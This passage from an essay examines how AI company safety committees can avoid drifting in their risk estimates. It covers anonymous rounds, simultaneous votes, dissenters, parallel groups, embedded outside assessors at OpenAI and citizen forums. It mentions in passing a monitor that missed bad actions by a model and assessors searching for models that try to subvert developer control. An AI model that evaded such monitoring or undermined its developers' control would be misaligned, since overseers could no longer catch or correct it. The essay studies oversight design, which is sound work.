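Suppose, for example, that the coordinator of the committee of seven reports only the median, 3 percent, and everyone moves a third of the way toward it in each round. G's estimate goes from 12 percent to 9, then 7, 5.7 and 4.8. After four rounds nobody is above the limit, although nobody has offered an argument and the median has not moved. A coordinator can guard against this by circulating reasons with the numbers, asking people with unusual estimates to explain them, and including the first-round estimates in the final report.

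Delphi's main drawback is that members can't talk to each other. An engineer who would have asked "which version did you test?" has to wait a round for the answer, and may never think of the next question. No AI company appears to have said that its safety body works this way.

### Votes, and whether to demand agreement

Simultaneous voting addresses herding. The best evidence comes from the FDA, whose panels voted unanimously much less often after the agency adopted it in 2007. The drawback is small, because members can still explain their votes aloud after everyone has voted.

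Simultaneous votes need not be secret. Secrecy protects members from a manager's displeasure, but it also protects those who vote carelessly. It also removes the threat of another judge's published dissent, which Sunstein and colleagues thought kept judges honest. As a compromise, a company could reveal how each member voted and why to a board committee, but not to the executives who set members' pay.

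OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to vote. The three reviewers who can each veto a training run offer the most protection if they judge separately, so the company could have them submit their decisions at the same time.

A committee can also send the executive all seven estimates instead of seeking agreement. Deliberative polls don't include a joint decision, and Luskin and colleagues accept that adding one may change the effect of discussion. But removing the joint decision alone is unlikely to prevent a shift, because the undergraduates in the early experiment on risk shifted after discussion whether or not they had to agree.

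Dropping the demand for consensus preserves information. If the committee had to produce one figure, the executive would read "2 percent" and never learn about G. But with seven figures, an executive who wants to release the model can pick the convenient ones, so the committee has less influence than it would with a common recommendation.

### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

A company with no skeptic on its committee can ask someone to act as devil's advocate and argue against the favored option, whatever they really think. This supplies missing arguments without the company having to recruit a real opponent.

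Sincere dissenters seem to work better than devil's advocates. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups with the sincere dissenter thought of more and better solutions. In a companion study, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. People may treat a role-player's objections as an exercise, and feel more confident once they have completed it.

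*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone privately preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports their first choice. Real disagreement reduced this habit more than the devil's advocate did, apparently by making members less confident. None of these experiments measured whether risk estimates drifted.

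OpenAI's guidelines for training runs have an employee write an objection report, which is close to the weaker version. OpenAI describes the wider set of structured safety documents as a step toward the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. Appointing a critic is better than having none, and a written objection is harder to dismiss than a spoken one. OpenAI could probably make this procedure more effective by choosing, for each run, the qualified employee with the highest private estimate of the risk to write the report.

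Sincere dissent is riskier than assigned dissent, because a colleague who really thinks the plan is dangerous can't say afterwards that they were only playing a role. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* says the company expects employees to raise concerns in "normal, good-faith dialogue", and includes a section on not retaliating against those who do. Three former safety researchers say their dismissal made colleagues afraid to speak. A written policy can't remove such fear by itself, and employees will believe it after they see someone object, lose the argument and keep their job.

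### How many dissenters, and under which rule

Two dissenters are harder to ignore than one. In Asch's experiments, people were much better at resisting a false majority when they had an ally, but a company that picks committee members at random will often fail to provide one. If 15 percent of eligible staff share a particular concern and the company draws a committee of seven at random from a large pool, there is about a 72 percent chance that fewer than two members will share that concern.

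| People on the committee who share the concern | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One | 40% |
| Two or more | 28% |

A lone dissenter is the likeliest result. To get two reliably, the company has to ask people what they think before it appoints them.

The value of each extra dissenter also depends on the decision rule. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned people to five-person groups with zero to five women. Each group chose a principle for distributing income, either by majority vote or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence, but the gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

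A majority that can outvote a small minority has little reason to listen to it, but a unanimity rule forces the majority to hear the minority out because it needs their consent. If people from the outnumbered group become the majority, majority rule lets them outvote the others. If the same holds for people who doubt that a model is safe, a committee with one or two doubters should require unanimity, and one with four or five can vote by majority. This is a large extrapolation, since the experiment concerned sex rather than opinions about AI, and measured voice and influence rather than accuracy.

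A unanimity rule also favors either complacency or alarm, depending on what happens when the committee deadlocks. If the company withholds a model whenever the committee fails to agree, G can stop a release alone, but F, who thinks the model is fine, can't start one. This protects against complacency but causes more mistaken delays. If the company releases the model unless the committee unanimously objects, F's vote is enough to ensure a release, and mistaken releases become more likely. A company should therefore decide what happens after a deadlock before it chooses unanimity, and before it knows who is on which side.

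### Parallel groups

A company can ask two or more committees to judge the same evidence separately. Each may drift, but they are less likely to drift for the same accidental reasons, such as a forceful first speaker.

In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Discussion improved the estimates as long as the groups did not influence one another.

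Discussion can be worthwhile if a company doesn't rely on just one group. Adding groups can help when their errors differ, as people's errors about the Eiffel Tower do. But it can't correct a mistake that all the groups share, and employees who have all read the same optimistic test report may share one.

Four committees of five also require 20 qualified people who have access to secret information and don't discuss the case informally. A small company may be unable to do this for every release. Two committees are more realistic, with the second meeting only when something about the first one's meeting looks wrong.

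### Was G persuaded or pressured?

The seven pairs of estimates can't show whether G learned something. The reasons might. Suppose G wrote before the meeting that the system that monitors the model had missed several bad actions during long tasks. G thought there was a 50 percent chance that this flaw was still present, and put the risk of serious harm at 22 percent if it was and 2 percent if it wasn't. If *q* is the chance that the flaw remains, G's estimate is

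*q* × 22% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

which gives 12 percent when *q* is one half. To come down to 4 percent without changing the other figures, G has to believe that *q* is only 10 percent. The odds that the flaw remains would have to fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 9, so G must have seen evidence nine times as likely to appear if somebody had fixed the flaw than if nobody had. A successful rerun of the same long tasks might be that strong. A colleague's assurance that the monitoring team is very good would not be.

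G's note after the meeting could take several forms.

| What G writes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The failures came from an old version. I have seen the results for the new one." | Persuasion by evidence that others can check |
| "The others know this system better than I do." | Deference, which is reasonable only if their judgments rest on something G lacks |
| "I still think the flaw is there, but we needed to settle on a figure." | Pressure |

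Suppose the other six members had never heard of the flaw, so their average of 2.5 percent was an estimate for a model without it. If they accepted G's other figures and the new 10 percent chance that the flaw remained, they should have finished at about 10% × 22% + 90% × 2.5%, or 4.5 percent, but they finished at 1.8. Even if G had good reason to lower the estimate, the others had reason to raise theirs, unless someone also gave them a separate reason to think the model was safe. If their notes contain no such reason, they drifted.

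People sometimes find respectable reasons for giving in, and may believe them. So someone who missed the meeting should check whether the test G cites exists and is strong enough to justify the change. The company could also ask for a third private estimate a week later. If G has gone back to 11 percent without any new test, the 4 percent was probably a concession.

Calling a second group after every meeting would be wasteful. A company could decide in advance to call one only when an estimate on the other side of the limit from the majority disappears and the reviewer can't find evidence strong enough to explain why. The same rule can guard against drift toward alarm. If six members of another committee start above 5 percent and the only member below it moves above it too, the company should ask for the same explanation.

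The second group needs G's original argument in its briefing, without G's name or the first group's conclusion. Otherwise its members may never think of the flaw. If one in seven qualified employees would put the risk above the limit, a fresh group of seven has a 34 percent chance, (6/7)⁷, of including none of them. The group's silence about the flaw would therefore be weak evidence that G was wrong, and a reasoned rejection of G's argument would be much better evidence.

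### Boards proposed for AI companies

Most writers on AI governance have said more about who should oversee a company than about how a committee should run its discussions. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out options for five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. A company could use this list to combine an independent board with private estimates and simultaneous votes, although nobody has tested that combination.

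Outside boards have a discouraging history in AI. Google's council never met. The Taser manufacturer Axon had a more established board, whose members voted eight to four in 2022 against a small trial of armed drones. Axon then announced a plan for Taser drones in schools, and nine members resigned. The board's mixed opinions and recorded vote did not stop the company from going ahead.

Release is also a late point to ask whether a model is safe. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps to automate their own research, and that some systems may never be released. They proposed two bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review.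 Separating monitoring from oversight gives a company two chances to notice a problem, but it would help less with drift if the board knew only what the team chose to report.

Outsiders are not necessarily more cautious than company staff. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) anonymously surveyed 51 experts about 50 safety practices, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Average agreement was 1.54 among AI company staff, 1.36 among people from civil society and 1.16 among academics. The groups did not differ significantly on any single practice, and the researchers had chosen people who already worked on the subject. Still, a company that added one of these academics to its committee might not have gained a stricter member. Outsiders help reduce drift if they bring different views or arguments, and their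 employer alone doesn't show whether they will.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has chosen to have outsiders examine its safety work instead of joining its safety committee. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that third-party assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", which is close to the worry about like-minded groups. In November 2026 the company announced that staff from four research organizations would work inside it. They examine evidence and report on it, but they don't join the Safety Advisory Group or vote on releases.

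Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's alignment tests.

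Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Comparing the letter with Transluce's terms shows how far the pilot goes.

| What the signatories asked for | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI decides on further requests |
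| No reward that depends on the findings | No payment at all. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment |
| Direct contact with the board | Assessors can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, which gets the full findings |
| Redactions only to protect certain critical interests | OpenAI can ask to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
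| Several evaluators, who can say where they disagree | Three other organizations take part, each with its own assignment |

The terms are better than those of some earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through, and METR did not always mark removals. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions, and Apollo can explain the limits of its own work.

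However, the company approves Transluce's embedded staff. Its stated reasons of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest are sensible, but whoever selects the examiners can influence where they start. The four organizations are also not parallel groups, because they mostly study different things. If Transluce misjudges the alignment tests, Goodfire's work on model internals may not reveal the mistake.

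Critics have complained most about limits on assessors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

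This restriction can make hidden profiles harder to uncover. The engineer who knows that a safeguard once failed may not be on the list, and may be reluctant to talk with the company listening. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and casual remarks can be wrong. But committees most often miss facts that only one person knows, and those facts tend to come out in casual remarks.

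OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving between the company and an assessor, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer. How much it helps depends on its length and on whether it covers job offers as well as past jobs.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticized AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators use, because its employment check covers only whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation. In METR's assessment of Anthropic that November, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also noted that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds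 that stake, Goodfire is examining OpenAI's models while partly owned by one of OpenAI's rivals. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the arrangement.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude many of the people who understand these models, because the field is small and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. American heart specialists use a milder rule when they write treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panelist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. This keeps the panelist's knowledge and removes the biased vote, but the panelist can still make biased arguments. That matters because witnesses at FDA meetings, who can't vote, showed the strongest link between money and opinion.

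Good findings also need to reach someone with the power to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if they carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a promising recipient because it can reach the board without going through the executives. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. Those two, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, are both on the committee.

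### What citizens can add

Several AI companies have also consulted the public. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. In 2025, the lab and several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, organized a forum on AI agents. Both forums used deliberative polling, which usually doesn't polarize people in a consistent direction.

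The forums sensibly dealt with principles, such as what a chatbot should tell its users, rather than whether a particular model was safe enough to release. In the example of the seven members, citizens would have no special insight into whether the monitoring flaw remains, even after a weekend's briefing. But the 5 percent limit is a value judgment. It depends on how people weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of serious harm, and on whether those who bear the harm also get the benefits. Company staff are no more entitled to make that judgment than anyone else, and they have more to gain from a lenient limit.

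A committee would also find it harder to reinterpret a limit under pressure if citizens had helped set it before anyone tested the model. The estimates could still drift, because a committee that wants to release a model can lower its risk estimate instead of raising the limit. Having citizens on the committee would not necessarily raise those estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave a lower chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 than the experts did.

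Recruiting a representative sample and preparing balanced materials for a citizens' forum takes far longer than a release schedule allows, so a forum suits a policy that will apply to many models. The company also chooses the question, so citizens who are asked how a chatbot should disclose its mistakes can't answer that the company should not have built it.

### Which designs have the best evidence

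The ranking below reflects how well researchers have tested each design, not how useful it would be if it worked.

| Design, best supported first | Main evidence | Against complacency | Against alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenters, preferably two | Randomly assigned judges, experiments with managers | Yes, if they doubt that the model is safe | Yes, if they doubt that it is dangerous |
| Anonymous rounds with reasons | Many comparisons of accuracy | Probably | Probably |
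| Private estimates, and facts before preferences | Laboratory experiments | Probably | Probably |
| Simultaneous votes | The FDA's change of procedure | If the first speakers favor release | If the first speakers oppose it |
| Parallel groups | One large experiment on factual questions | Unless the groups share a blind spot | Unless the groups share a blind spot |
| Unanimity when dissenters are few | One experiment on voice and influence | If deadlock means no release | If deadlock means release |
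| Outside assessors | No results on decisions yet | Plausible | Doubtful |
| No demand for consensus | Early groups shifted without it | Little by itself | Little by itself |

Sincere dissenters rank first because evidence from both real decisions and experiments supports them, though the judges may have changed their votes without changing their opinions. The middle of the ranking is debatable, since someone who trusts field evidence more than laboratory evidence would put simultaneous votes above private estimates. The order hardly matters in practice because a committee can adopt both in an afternoon.

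The last two columns are mostly inferences. Hardly any of these studies separated drift toward lower risk estimates from drift toward higher ones, so the evidence can't show that a design works better in one direction. Companies do, however, apply the designs differently in the two directions. OpenAI uses objection reports to find flaws in the argument that a training run is safe, and its assessors look for dangers the company has missed. Neither is likely to correct a committee that has become too alarmed. The company could also ask an employee who sincerely thinks a proposed delay is a mistake to write an objection report on it.
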